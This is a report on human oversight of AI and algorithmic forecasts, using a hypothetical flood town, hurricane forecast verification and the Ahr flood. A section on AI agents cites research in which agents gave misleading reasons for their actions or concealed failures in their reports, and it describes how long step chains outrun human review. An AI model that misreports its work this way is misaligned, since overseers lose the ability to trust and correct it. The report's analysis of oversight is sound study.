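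The evidence on legitimacy comes mainly from individual cases. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing because they kept their discretion, although the court had concerns about the score's accuracy. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, while admitting that the system was wrong 96% of the time. These cases show how the promise of human oversight reassures people, but not how often it leads governments to adopt a bad tool.

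Sterz and colleagues reply that the research is mixed, and cite cases in which operators did identify errors by automated systems. Green also acknowledges one such case, an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory experiments. A judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have offended, while a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. Evidence from one kind of work may therefore not apply to the other, and forecasters' own results are a better guide to forecasting.

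The rarity of errors also weakens the third step. Green argues that people typically override algorithms in harmful ways, but although 78% of the overrides by Ostrey's hydrologist are mistakes, the town still benefits if an uncorrected error does more than 3.5 times as much harm as an unwarranted override. An overseer can therefore be useful even when most of their overrides are wrong. When they are, the agency should have to show that the errors its staff catch would do more harm than the ones they introduce, which few agencies could do today.

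Part of the argument holds even if overseers are excellent. A model that ranks streets for flood protection by house value will rank rich areas higher. An engineer who corrects every wrong house price will make that ranking more accurate without making it fairer.

Green proposes a two-stage review of algorithms rather than banning them or removing people from decisions. In the first stage, an agency would have to justify the tool in a written report that covers whether the use is acceptable at all, how much discretion the decision needs, and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would also have to show that the oversight works, through experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report, and the agency could not use the tool without their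 approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in a similar way.

In this report's terms, Green wants stronger human-in-command oversight, in which approval would require evidence about the people on the loop. Under this proposal, Ostrey's council would vote on the flood model only after seeing how many planted errors its hydrologist caught.

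One objection to testing is its cost. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources. A town with one hydrologist cannot run a trial, but a national weather service could test the same model and screen with 50 forecasters and share the results with every town. That seems a better use of money than 50 checklists. A second objection is that waiting for evidence can do harm, because Ostrey would have no flood model in the meantime. Green points out that rejecting one tool leaves other reforms open, such as buying a second gauge. Even so, for hazards, the agency should compare the proposed arrangement with the warnings people get now rather than with a perfect system.

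### When the system takes hundreds of steps

All of this assumes that the overseer has a single result to check, such as one forecast. But AI agents built on language models carry out long tasks by themselves, searching for data, running software and choosing each next step based on the output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce intermediate results faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Many agents ask for permission as they go, but users who receive repeated requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

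Suppose Ostrey's council has an agent prepare an evacuation. The agent collects the gauge readings, fetches rainfall forecasts, runs a flood simulation, selects the streets and writes the messages, all in 200 steps. If each step has a 99.5% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.995^200, or about 37%. At ten seconds a step, the hydrologist would need 33 minutes to check them all, but a ten-minute intervention window leaves time for only 60. If one step is wrong and the hydrologist checks 60 at random, the chance that the faulty step is among them is 30%. If the hydrologist has a 70% chance of recognising the error when checking that step, they will catch it about one time in five.

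Errors also spread from step to step. If the agent enters the wrong height for the quay wall early on, the later steps may all be correct except that they rely on that height. The agent's own account may not help the overseer notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading reasons for their actions or concealed failures in their reports. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. If developers train the next model on tired overseers' approvals, they may reward the errors that the overseers missed.

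Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses at strategic points and design screens that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate overseers and teach them to recognise fatigue. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programming, so it is unknown how well these measures would work in a flood office. For Ostrey, a pause would be most useful just before the messages go out. The hydrologist could ignore most of the 200 steps and compare the list of streets with a flood map that the agent did not make.

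Another AI model could read all 200 steps, but it would have its own sensitivity and threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* tests whether a long record of apparently rigorous work makes errors harder for such a model to catch, or makes the model more likely to reject work whether or not it is sound. The study's title describes a shift in the decision criterion, or threshold. A council that used an AI checker would therefore need to measure how often it flags sound work as well as how often it catches errors.

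### What helps overseers catch errors

Explanations are the most popular way to help overseers notice errors, but one of the least reliable. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a machine-learning system. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer from a language model often stuck with their first answer or did worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are too imprecise to say how large the effect was. EDPS also cites research showing that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is difficult and the explanation is simple. An explanation probably helps most when the overseer can check it against something.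 For example, a hydrologist can check the claim that "the gauge rose 50 centimetres in one minute", but not that "rainfall contributed 40% to this forecast".

In at least one trial, people using AI advice did better when they were shown how uncertain it was. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases, three of them with planted errors in ChatGPT-5.1's advice. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal that combined accuracy ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. The signal gave physicians a reason to look harder at particular cases, which general training cannot do. A similar signal for flood forecasts could compare several models, but it would stay green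 whenever they all used data from the same faulty gauge.

Training and awareness are weaker remedies. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed wrong advice. The EDPS recommends letting trainees experience actual system failures, which research has found can reduce the bias.

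Planted test errors keep people alert and measure how many errors they catch. Airport security uses software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. Ostrey could replay an old gauge failure on the hydrologist's screen, provided the system withdrew the resulting message before it reached anyone's phone. If the hydrologist caught 14 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 48% and 85%, so the council would need several years of tests to get a precise figure.

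Planting errors to test overseers makes errors seem more common than they are, which makes overseers quicker to reject a result. A hydrologist tested this way will catch more real errors but also override more correct forecasts. One who has seen 20 planted gauge failures may mistake a real one for a test.

A second person can help if the two work independently. EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which one person reviews another's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. The parallel version prevents the first opinion from influencing the second. If Ostrey had two hydrologists with the same ability, whose mistakes were independent, the result would depend on whether either could override a forecast or both had to agree:

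| Who can override | Errors caught, out of 20 | Right forecasts overridden, out of 980 | Share of overrides that are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hydrologist | 14 | 49 | 22% |
| Either of two | 18.2 | 95.6 | 16% |
| Two who must agree | 9.8 | 2.5 | 80% |

It makes sense to let either hydrologist add a flood warning alone, because a missed flood does so much harm. The council might require both to agree before cancelling a warning, if it can reach the second hydrologist in time. Two people who trained together and watch the same screen will make many of the same mistakes, so the gain from having both will be smaller in practice than in the table.

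A town with one hydrologist can get part of the benefit by having the hydrologist make an estimate before seeing the model's. Green cites experiments in which such a preliminary judgement improved decisions made with an algorithm. There is no time for this during a flash flood, but Ostrey's engineers could easily do it with the drains. Before opening the model's list, each could write down the 20 drains they would rebuild, and then inspect any that appear on only one of the two lists.

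## Whether human changes improve AI forecasts

Hurricane forecasters, unlike the engineers who review Ostrey's list of drains, find out within days whether they were right, so their record is a good test of whether people improve on AI. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center weigh all the available models before issuing an official forecast. Each year the center publishes the errors of its official forecasts and of the main models.

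A specialist makes every forecast the centre issues, so this is human-in-the-loop oversight. The scores are still relevant to human-on-the-loop oversight because they show how accurate the public forecast would have been if the centre had issued a model's track by default and nobody had changed it.

### How specialists make an official forecast

Every six hours during a storm, the centre forecasts the storm's position and strongest winds at eight times between 12 hours and five days ahead. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a forecast starting from conditions at 12:00 goes out at 15:00, before the main American physics-based model finishes its own 12:00 run at about 16:00. The centre therefore uses that model's 06:00 run and shifts the predicted track to match the storm's actual position at 12:00.

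The specialist on duty then compares the tracks. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while AI models apply patterns learned from decades of past weather. Consensus aids are formulas that combine several models into one forecast. The centre's HCCA aid, for instance, weights each model by its past performance and is meant to correct the models' biases. The specialist can stay close to a consensus aid, lean towards one model, or depart from all of them.

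In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, gives two reasons for not simply following a model. Individual models can change their forecasts wildly from one run to the next, and specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure.

After the season, the centre reconstructs where each storm really went. The track error is the distance between that position and the forecast one. Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the centre also calculates skill. This compares the forecast with a simple baseline that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere:

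skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, and one that is no better than the baseline has a skill of zero.

### The 2025 season

In 2025 the centre first used AI weather models, including one from Google DeepMind, in its daily work. The table gives average track errors in kilometres, converted from the nautical miles in the report by Cangialosi and colleagues. Within each ocean basin, both columns cover the same forecasts.

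| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 58 | 49 | 51 | 51 |
| 48 | 91 | 77 | 76 | 72 |
| 72 | 151 | 123 | 97 | 84 |
| 96 | 211 | 207 | 144 | 105 |
| 120 | 312 | 321 | 207 | 162 |

In the Atlantic, the model beat the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and its errors were 15 to 18% smaller between 24 and 72 hours. The official forecast was slightly better at five days. In the eastern Pacific, the two performed about equally for the first day and a half. After that, the model led by 6% at two days, 27% at four and 22% at five.

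Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model's Atlantic lead as slight, which is fair in terms of skill. Two days ahead, the baseline's average error was 354 kilometres, and the official forecast had a skill of 74% and the model 78%. But the baseline is so poor that any good forecast scores well against it. Someone deciding which stretch of coast to warn would care more about the 14-kilometre difference in average error between the model and the official forecast.

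One season provides little evidence. The model wasn't available for the first two Atlantic storms, so the 103 Atlantic forecasts made three days ahead come from at most about 11 storms. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so the effective sample is smaller than 103.

In 2025, the AI model predicted where hurricanes went better than forecasters did, but it did not beat them on intensity, the strength of a storm's winds. In the Atlantic, the official forecast and the model had similar intensity errors at most forecast times. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast's errors were 7 to 21% smaller than the model's at every forecast time.

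### Comparisons without the best model

The centre also reports that its forecasters do better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum winds rise by at least 56 km/h within 24 hours. In both basins the official forecast caught more of these episodes and had a higher critical success index, which is the number of correct alarms divided by the sum of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. Ostrey's flood model, which caught 12 floods, missed 3 and raised 8 false alarms, would score 12/23, or 52%.

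However, this comparison pools the seasons from 2023 to 2025, and DeepMind's model ran for only part of the 2025 season. The centre compares forecasts only for times when it has all of them, so DeepMind's model is very unlikely to have been among those the forecasters beat.

From 2023 to 2025, the official forecast for four and five days ahead was also more consistent, changing less from one cycle to the next than the forecasts of three global physics-based models and two consensus aids. This comparison also left out DeepMind's model. Both results show that specialists add something to the older models, but not whether they add anything to DeepMind's, which now matters most.

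In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that verification over many storms shows the official forecast to be the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". That fits the National Hurricane Center's three-year record in the Atlantic, where the official forecast had about 5% more skill than the best individual model at most forecast times. But that comparison leaves out DeepMind's model, and Hogsett's claim is wrong for Atlantic tracks up to three days ahead in 2025. Hogsett has since left the centre to found a forecasting company, and told Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, that the AI models look like a big jump in skill.

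### The 2026 season

The model has kept its lead in forecasting storm tracks. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) presents figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. DeepMind's track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and the HCCA consensus aid beat both. According to Lowry, the model was still ahead of the official track forecast in both oceans by mid-October.

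These figures are preliminary. The centre dated its review of 2025 to the end of March, so a full review of 2026 is probably some months away. The sample is also weighted towards the eastern Pacific. WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026) counts 20 named storms there and 10 in the Atlantic, one of which became a hurricane.

That hurricane, Isaias, struck Florida on 9 October. Three days earlier, the traditional American and European models had put its landfall near Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's model had predicted landfall in Florida from the start. But the centre's director, Michael Brennan, said in Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) that the official forecast of the storm's intensity was 20 to 40% more accurate than the model's. He added that the model had forecast the track of Hurricane Simon in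 the eastern Pacific poorly. The season averages matter more than single storms, which can be picked to favour either the model or the official forecast.

In August 2026, a paper in Nature reported that the model gives about an extra day of accuracy. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) explains that, for storms in 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. This compares the model with other models, so it doesn't show what forecasters add. Franklin and several of the centre's staff co-wrote the paper, which is a reason for other people to repeat the calculations, though track error leaves little room for favouritism because it is a distance on a map.

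### What the forecasters had already seen

The specialists who made the official forecast had seen the model's forecast, so comparing the two does not compare human forecasting alone with AI. In October 2025, for example, the centre predicted for the first time that a hurricane still at Category 1, Melissa, would reach Category 5, the highest category. Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that forecasters wrote at the time that DeepMind's model had increased their confidence. If the official forecast of Melissa was good, that was partly because of the model.

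The forecasters also came to rely on the model more during the season. In *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, Norcross (2026) recalls that the model steadily gained credibility until the centre was confident enough to make the Melissa forecast. The 2025 average therefore mixes months when forecasters treated the model as an experiment with months when they relied on it.

The comparison with consensus aids is just as hard to interpret. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official track forecast was better than HCCA up to four days ahead, with errors 6% smaller at two days. The specialists could see DeepMind's model that year, but the centre added it to some of its consensus aids only in 2026. The smaller errors could come from the specialists' knowledge of storms, or from moving HCCA's track a little towards a better model, which requires only knowing which model is better.

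Specialists also aim for consistency from one forecast to the next, which track error does not measure. When a model's track jumps, they prefer to move the official forecast gradually until they can tell whether the change is real. Local 10 reports that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this, because people find it hard to make costly decisions, such as whether to evacuate, when the forecast swings back and forth.

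During Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were much smaller overall than the official forecast's. However, DeepMind's forecasts jumped around while the official track moved steadily east, and Franklin thought the official forecast had converged on the storm's path sooner. Average errors include the accuracy the centre gave up for stability but don't measure the benefit of that stability.

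If the centre had published DeepMind's track unchanged in 2025, its average error would have been smaller at most forecast times in both basins. This comparison doesn't show whether the specialists' changes made the forecasts worse or improved a blend of models that was less accurate than DeepMind's to begin with.

### A comparison that would isolate the human contribution

The centre could find out by recording four forecasts for each storm, starting from the same data:

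- the AI model's forecast, unchanged
- a formula forecast, which combines all the models, including the AI one, with weights fixed in advance
- a blind forecast, which a specialist makes from everything except the AI model
- an informed forecast, which a specialist makes from everything

The human contribution is the difference in average error between the formula forecast and the informed one. Suppose that, two days ahead, the formula is wrong by 75 kilometres on average and the informed specialist by 70. The specialist has then removed 5 kilometres of error that no fixed combination of models could remove. If the specialist is wrong by 80 kilometres, the human changes made the forecast worse. The difference in error between the blind and informed forecasts measures how much the AI model helps the specialist.

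A specialist who saw the model's track at noon will still remember it at six o'clock. The centre would therefore have to assign whole storms at random to the blind or informed specialist, or have two people work on every storm without talking to each other. Only the informed forecast would go to the public, so the experiment would not put anyone at greater risk. With about 30 named storms a year in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, a small difference could take several seasons to show up. The centre would also have to keep running an old version of the model for comparison, since developers now update AI models every few months or even weeks.

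Researchers could get an answer faster by using past storms. Google DeepMind has published the model's code and trained weights, so researchers can run it on storms from before 2025. Specialists made the official forecasts for those storms without seeing the model's results, because the centre did not yet have it. Researchers could compare those forecasts with the model's, using only storms that were not in its training data. To test forecasts made with the model's results, they could replay past storms for today's specialists, but they would have to disguise the storms because forecasters would remember where well-known ones such as Katrina went.

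The researchers should score forecasts on stability as well as distance from the actual landfall. They should also include a smoothed version of the model in the comparison, because a formula can avoid sudden jumps too. If four successive runs put landfall at 0, 100, 20 and 120 kilometres east of a port, averaging each run with the one before gives a much steadier 50, 60 and 70. But if the storm arrives at 120, the latest run was right and the smoothed forecast is 50 kilometres out. Specialists add value here only if they are better than averaging at separating real shifts from random jumps.

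### When people and AI work together elsewhere

Experiments in other fields come closer to isolating the human contribution, because researchers can test people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were more favourable in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

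Whether people and AI did better together depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on telling bird species apart, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they were right only 69% of the time. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognizing when the AI is wrong and should be overridden.

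The hurricane results fit this pattern quite well. For storm track, where DeepMind's model is better, the official forecast is less accurate than the model but more accurate than the older aids. For intensity, where the specialists are at least as good as the model, the official forecast is competitive with it. These results can't confirm the pattern, because nobody knows how the specialists would have done without the model. Unlike most participants in the experiments, hurricane specialists also have years of practice, get prompt feedback on every forecast, and can choose among many models rather than accept or reject one answer.

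Swiss avalanche forecasters use a model as a second opinion on the danger level. Techel, Purves and colleagues (2025) found in *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?* that models did about as well as human forecasts. A second opinion is most likely to help when, as here, neither side is clearly better, because the two may make different mistakes. As with Ostrey's drains, it works best if forecasters write down their own judgement before they look at the model's forecast. A service that kept both records would also have most of the data for the comparison that the hurricane centre lacks. Unlike hurricane forecasters, though, it would have to infer the actual danger level from avalanches and snow tests, because no instrument measures it.

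Advocates of automation can cite a 2025 *Scientific Reports* study by Dcruz and colleagues, in which an AI system made better disaster decisions than people. The Watchers' *Structured AI beats humans in disaster decision-making by 39%* describes how the system splits a disaster into scenarios, each with five levels of decision. At each level, specialised models assess information such as messages from victims, satellite images and drone photographs. A person or a trained algorithm then chooses what to do. The algorithm was right 88% of the time, and the people 61 to 66%.

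The headline figure of 39% is relative. The absolute gap was 22 to 27 percentage points, which is still large, but the human answers came through a public web app from people described as victims, volunteers and stakeholders. The cases came from standard research datasets of tweets and images, so participants were choosing answers on a screen rather than dispatching rescue crews. An experienced emergency manager would know things the datasets omit, such as which bridge is closed. The study also compared the algorithm with people deciding for themselves, so it can't show whether an expert reviewing the algorithm's choices would have improved or worsened them.

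### The argument from accuracy

If a model is more accurate than the people who revise its forecasts, it seems wrong to give those people the final say. The argument is that forecasts exist to help others avoid harm, and smaller errors help them avoid more of it. If the forecasts that people issue are worse than the model's, their changes do harm on balance and they should stop making them. For hurricane tracks, two seasons of results now support the claim that the model is more accurate, and the forecasters' expertise is not a good reason to dismiss those results.

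But a source can be less accurate than a model and still improve the forecast. Suppose Ostrey's model typically misjudges the height of a flood by 40 centimetres and the hydrologist by 50, with neither consistently too high or too low. If their errors are independent, the best combination gives the model 61% of the weight and the hydrologist 39%, and it is typically wrong by only 31 centimetres. The hydrologist's estimate deserves some weight as long as:

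correlation between their errors < model's typical error ÷ hydrologist's typical error

Here the limit is 40/50, or 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, the best combination is wrong by about 38 centimetres, and at 0.8 the hydrologist's forecast adds nothing. A hydrologist who sees the model's forecast first and adjusts it slightly will share most of its errors, so the correlation could easily exceed the limit.

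This is a good reason to keep asking for the hydrologist's estimate, but not to give the hydrologist the final say, because a formula could combine the two estimates. A hydrologist with the final say decides each time how much weight to give the model, from all to none. That is better than a formula only if the hydrologist can tell when the model is likely to be wrong. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected suggest that people are often bad at this when the AI is better than they are, and automation bias can also make them follow the AI when they shouldn't.

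The value of letting hurricane specialists change AI forecasts depends mainly on whether they can tell in advance which changes will help, and average errors do not show this. Suppose specialists change 100 forecasts, improving 20 by 60 kilometres each and making 80 worse by 20 kilometres each. The average error rises by 4 kilometres. If the specialists made all 20 good changes for a reason they could name in advance, such as aircraft data showing that the storm had moved, the forecasting centre should keep those changes and drop the rest, rather than take away the specialists' final say and lose all 100.

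*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI models tend to underestimate storm strength. A specialist could add a few knots to every forecast, but software can make the same correction without a person stepping in each time. Local 10 reports that ECMWF's correction cut its AI model's intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. As developers fix the errors that follow a pattern, people will have to improve forecasts by catching the ones that don't, which are the hardest to catch.

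Track error is also a weaker guide to harm than it looks. An error of 30 kilometres that puts a city on the wrong side of the storm can do more harm than one of 80 kilometres over open sea. Brennan told NPR, in an interview carried in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), that specialists give people continuity and translate the forecast into the hazards they need to pay attention to. The centre also forecasts storm surge and issues warnings, and a model's track score does not measure how well it would do either. But these are stronger reasons to keep the specialists' other work than to keep their changes to the track, because specialists could write the warnings just as well from a track they had not changed.

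Rare failures are a better reason to keep a person in charge. Two seasons are too few to show how the model behaves in a storm unlike any in its training data, and a bad forecast of one such storm could outweigh many small gains. Lowry told NPR that forecasters don't know why an AI model gets a forecast right or wrong, which makes such a failure harder to anticipate. But forecasters may be no better in a storm unlike any they have seen, and nobody has shown that they would override the model when it mattered. The risk of rare failures therefore supports keeping the power to override the model, and keeping the physics-based models that might give forecasters grounds to do so, but it doesn't support overriding the model every six hours.

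The evidence therefore favours changing the default for track forecasts rather than removing the specialists. The centre could start each track forecast from a formula that includes the AI model, and let specialists depart from it if they record why. It could leave intensity forecasts as they are, since specialists remain competitive there. After each season, it could score the departures by the reason given and tell the specialists which reasons had led to better forecasts.

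## From a forecast probability to a decision to act

Suppose Ostrey's flood model gives a 15% chance that the river will overtop the quay wall. The council has to decide whether that is high enough to justify paying a contractor to put up temporary barriers. The decision depends on what the barriers cost, how much damage they would prevent and whether the crew can finish in time, and even an accurate forecast doesn't include this information.

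### Five conditions for using a forecast

The council first needs enough lead time. If the barriers take six hours to put up, a forecast that arrives four hours before the flood is too late for the council to use them, though people could still move their cars.

It also needs a calibrated probability, because a model that overstates the chance of a flood will make it pay for barriers too often.

People need to know what a forecast means locally, such as which streets will flood and how deeply. A forecast that the river will reach 4 metres at the gauge is little help to a family on Quay Road until someone works out that their kitchen will be under 60 centimetres of water. An expert quoted in a TerraDaily report on early cash aid said forecasts should ideally be accurate for a single village or community.

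The action must be ready and funded. In Ostrey, that means barriers in a shed, a contractor who answers the phone at night, and an official who is allowed to spend the money.

Finally, the council needs a channel to the people affected, including those who are asleep or have no smartphone.

A better model improves only the first three of the five conditions. If each condition held on 90% of occasions, independently of the others, all five would hold on only 59%. Pelumi and Ogunwumi (2026), in *From early warnings to anticipatory action*, report that many households in Kogi, a Nigerian state where the Niger and Benue rivers meet, hear the warnings and know the danger but lack the money, options or help to move their belongings or leave.

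### The cost-loss rule

Once the council can act, it can use the cost-loss rule to decide whether it should. Let *C* be the cost of protection, *L* the loss that protection would prevent, and *p* the probability of a flood. If the council puts up the barriers, it pays *C* whether or not the river floods. If it doesn't, it loses *L* with probability *p*, which averages *pL*. Acting is cheaper when *C* is less than *pL*, or:

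p > C ÷ L

The ratio *C*/*L* is the action threshold, the probability above which the council should act. *L* includes only the loss that the barriers would prevent. If a flood would do 5 million euros of damage and the barriers would prevent 2 million of it, *L* is 2 million.

Suppose the barriers cost 200,000 euros each time. The threshold is then 200,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 10%, so a calibrated forecast of 15% justifies putting them up. But if the river floods on only 6% of the occasions when the model says 15%, the barriers cost more than they save. The table shows what would happen if the council acted on 100 such forecasts:

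| | Calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Floods after 100 forecasts of 15% | 15 | 6 |
| Cost of the barriers | €20 million | €20 million |
| Losses prevented | €30 million | €12 million |
| Result | €10 million saved | €8 million lost |

The overconfident model may still be useful. If floods have followed 6% of its 15% forecasts and 12% of its 30% forecasts, the council can ignore the first kind and act on the second. Measuring those rates takes time, though. If a calibrated model made 50 separate forecasts of 15%, three or fewer floods would follow only about 5% of the time, so three floods would be fairly good evidence of overconfidence. If Ostrey's model gives five such forecasts a year, the council will need ten years to collect 50.

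The rule can also expose a badly chosen threshold. Ostrey's system sends evacuation messages when the chance of a flood exceeds 60%, which makes sense only if an evacuation costs 60% as much as the loss it prevents. Since the council considers a missed flood much worse than a needless evacuation, it should have chosen a much lower threshold, unless the model's probabilities are far too high.

### Lives, false alarms and unequal losses

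So far *L* has included only property. If the barriers would also prevent an average of one death per flood, and the council values preventing a death at 4 million euros, *L* rises to 6 million and the threshold falls to 3.3%. A council that leaves deaths out of *L* and keeps the threshold at 10% in effect values them at zero, though many people dislike putting a price on a life and any figure is open to dispute.

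Protective action can also kill people. A frail patient may not survive being moved from the clinic at night, and people who leave home late may drive into the water. *C* should include these risks, so the threshold for evacuating the clinic could be higher than for a campsite, even though the clinic's patients are more vulnerable.

False alarms are a normal result of following the rule. If the council acts whenever a calibrated forecast gives a 15% chance of flooding, about 85% of those actions will be false alarms. The rule includes the cost of each false alarm but not its effect on how people respond to the next warning. This matters little for barriers, which work whether or not anyone believes the forecast, but an evacuation depends on people's trust. Suppose an evacuation also costs 200,000 euros and prevents a loss of 2 million. If half the residents stay at home next time because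 the last three warnings were false alarms, the evacuation prevents a loss of only 1 million. Unless its cost falls too, the threshold doubles from 10% to 20%.

People in the same town can also have good reasons to respond differently to the same forecast. For a tenant in a basement flat, hiring a van might cost 100 euros and save belongings worth 5,000, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 2%. A café owner who would lose 3,000 euros by closing to move the kitchen upstairs, and save equipment worth 6,000, should do so only above 50%. At 15%, the tenant should hire the van and the café should stay open. If the council only issues an alert above 10%, the tenant won't hear about a 5% chance of a flood and the café owner can't tell a 15% chance from a 60% one, so the council should publish the probability as well.

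Adding up everyone's losses in euros also hides how differently the same loss can affect people. Losing 5,000 euros might ruin the tenant but barely affect the owner of the hotel next door. The council could give more weight to losses that people cannot recover from, but that is a political choice that does not depend on the forecast.

### Waiting for the next forecast

The simple rule assumes that the council must decide now. Ostrey's model runs every six hours, so officials can wait for the next result. Suppose today's 15% forecast has a 20% chance of rising to 55% in the next run and an 80% chance of falling to 5%. The probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is 15%, as it should be for a calibrated model.

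If the council waits, it will put up the barriers only if the forecast rises. Its average cost, including flood damage that the barriers could have prevented, depends on how well they still work after the delay:

| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Put up the barriers now | €200,000 |
| Wait, if the barriers would still prevent the whole €2 million | €120,000 |
| Wait, if they would then prevent only half of it | €230,000 |

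Waiting saves money in the second row because the council usually finds that it doesn't need the barriers. In the third row, the council loses more from late protection than it saves by waiting. The two choices break even if the delay makes the barriers prevent about 36% less loss. An official who wants to wait should therefore ask the forecasters when the next run is due and the contractor how much of the work the crew could still finish after that.

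Decision-makers often have options besides acting or waiting. For example, calling in the crew and loading the trucks might cost 10,000 euros and would keep the full protection available for another six hours.

### The Ahr valley, July 2021

On 14 July 2021, extreme rain fell on the Eifel hills in western Germany, and that night the river Ahr flooded its valley. In the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, 135 people died, almost all of them in the Ahr valley. The state's forecasters used a conventional hydrological model rather than AI, but officials could make the same mistakes with forecasts from any model.

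Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hochwasser im Juli 2021*, the state environment agency's own report, list the forecasts and warnings. The findings of the criminal investigation appear in Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Ergebnis der Ermittlungen der Staatsanwaltschaft Koblenz im Zusammenhang mit der Flutkatastrophe* (2024), the justice minister's account to the state parliament. Together they give this sequence, in which the forecasts are for the highest water level at the village of Altenahr:

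| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The agency issues a red warning, for a flood above the 20-year size |
| 15:26 | It forecasts a peak of 519 cm |
| 17:17 | It issues its highest warning, for a flood above the 50-year size |
| 17:40 | The district's emergency command team meets |
| 18:25 | The agency lowers the forecast to 406 cm |
| 20:43 | It raises the forecast to 692 cm |
| About 21:00 | The command team recognises the danger to towns on the lower Ahr |
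| 22:24 | The agency raises the forecast to 707 cm |
| 23:09 | The district recommends clearing 50 metres on each side of the river |
| About 02:00 | The river peaks at Altenahr at about 10 metres |

The forecast at 15:26 came ten and a half hours before the peak at Altenahr, although streets there flooded well before that and places upstream had less time. It predicted a water level far above the record of 371 centimetres, set in 2016. Anyone who waited three hours for the next forecast saw the predicted level fall by more than a metre, after a new weather forecast predicted less rain and a gauge upstream stopped working. Meanwhile, the river was rising by 44 centimetres an hour, more than three times as fast as at 14:00. Both forecasts were above the record, so a rule to start evacuating whenever the forecast exceeded the record would have applied both times.

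Officials also had no forecast probability. At 14:00 the agency's model had produced 20 forecasts, each based on a different weather forecast, and their predicted peak water levels at Altenahr differed by more than 3.5 metres. For small rivers like the Ahr, the agency published only a single line, which it called an estimate. It has since decided to show the range. But the range would also have been too low, because the rainfall was mostly near the top of what the 20 weather forecasts had predicted, and in places above it.

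The forecasts gave little information about local effects. The automatic email the district received at 15:26 showed a curve with a gap at the peak, because the agency had never worked out how much water corresponded to such a high level. The app warning sent with the highest alert told people along the whole river to stay out of cellars and underground garages and to protect buildings near the water, but it named no streets or depths. The existing hazard maps would not have provided these details, since the flood spread well beyond the area they showed for an extreme event.

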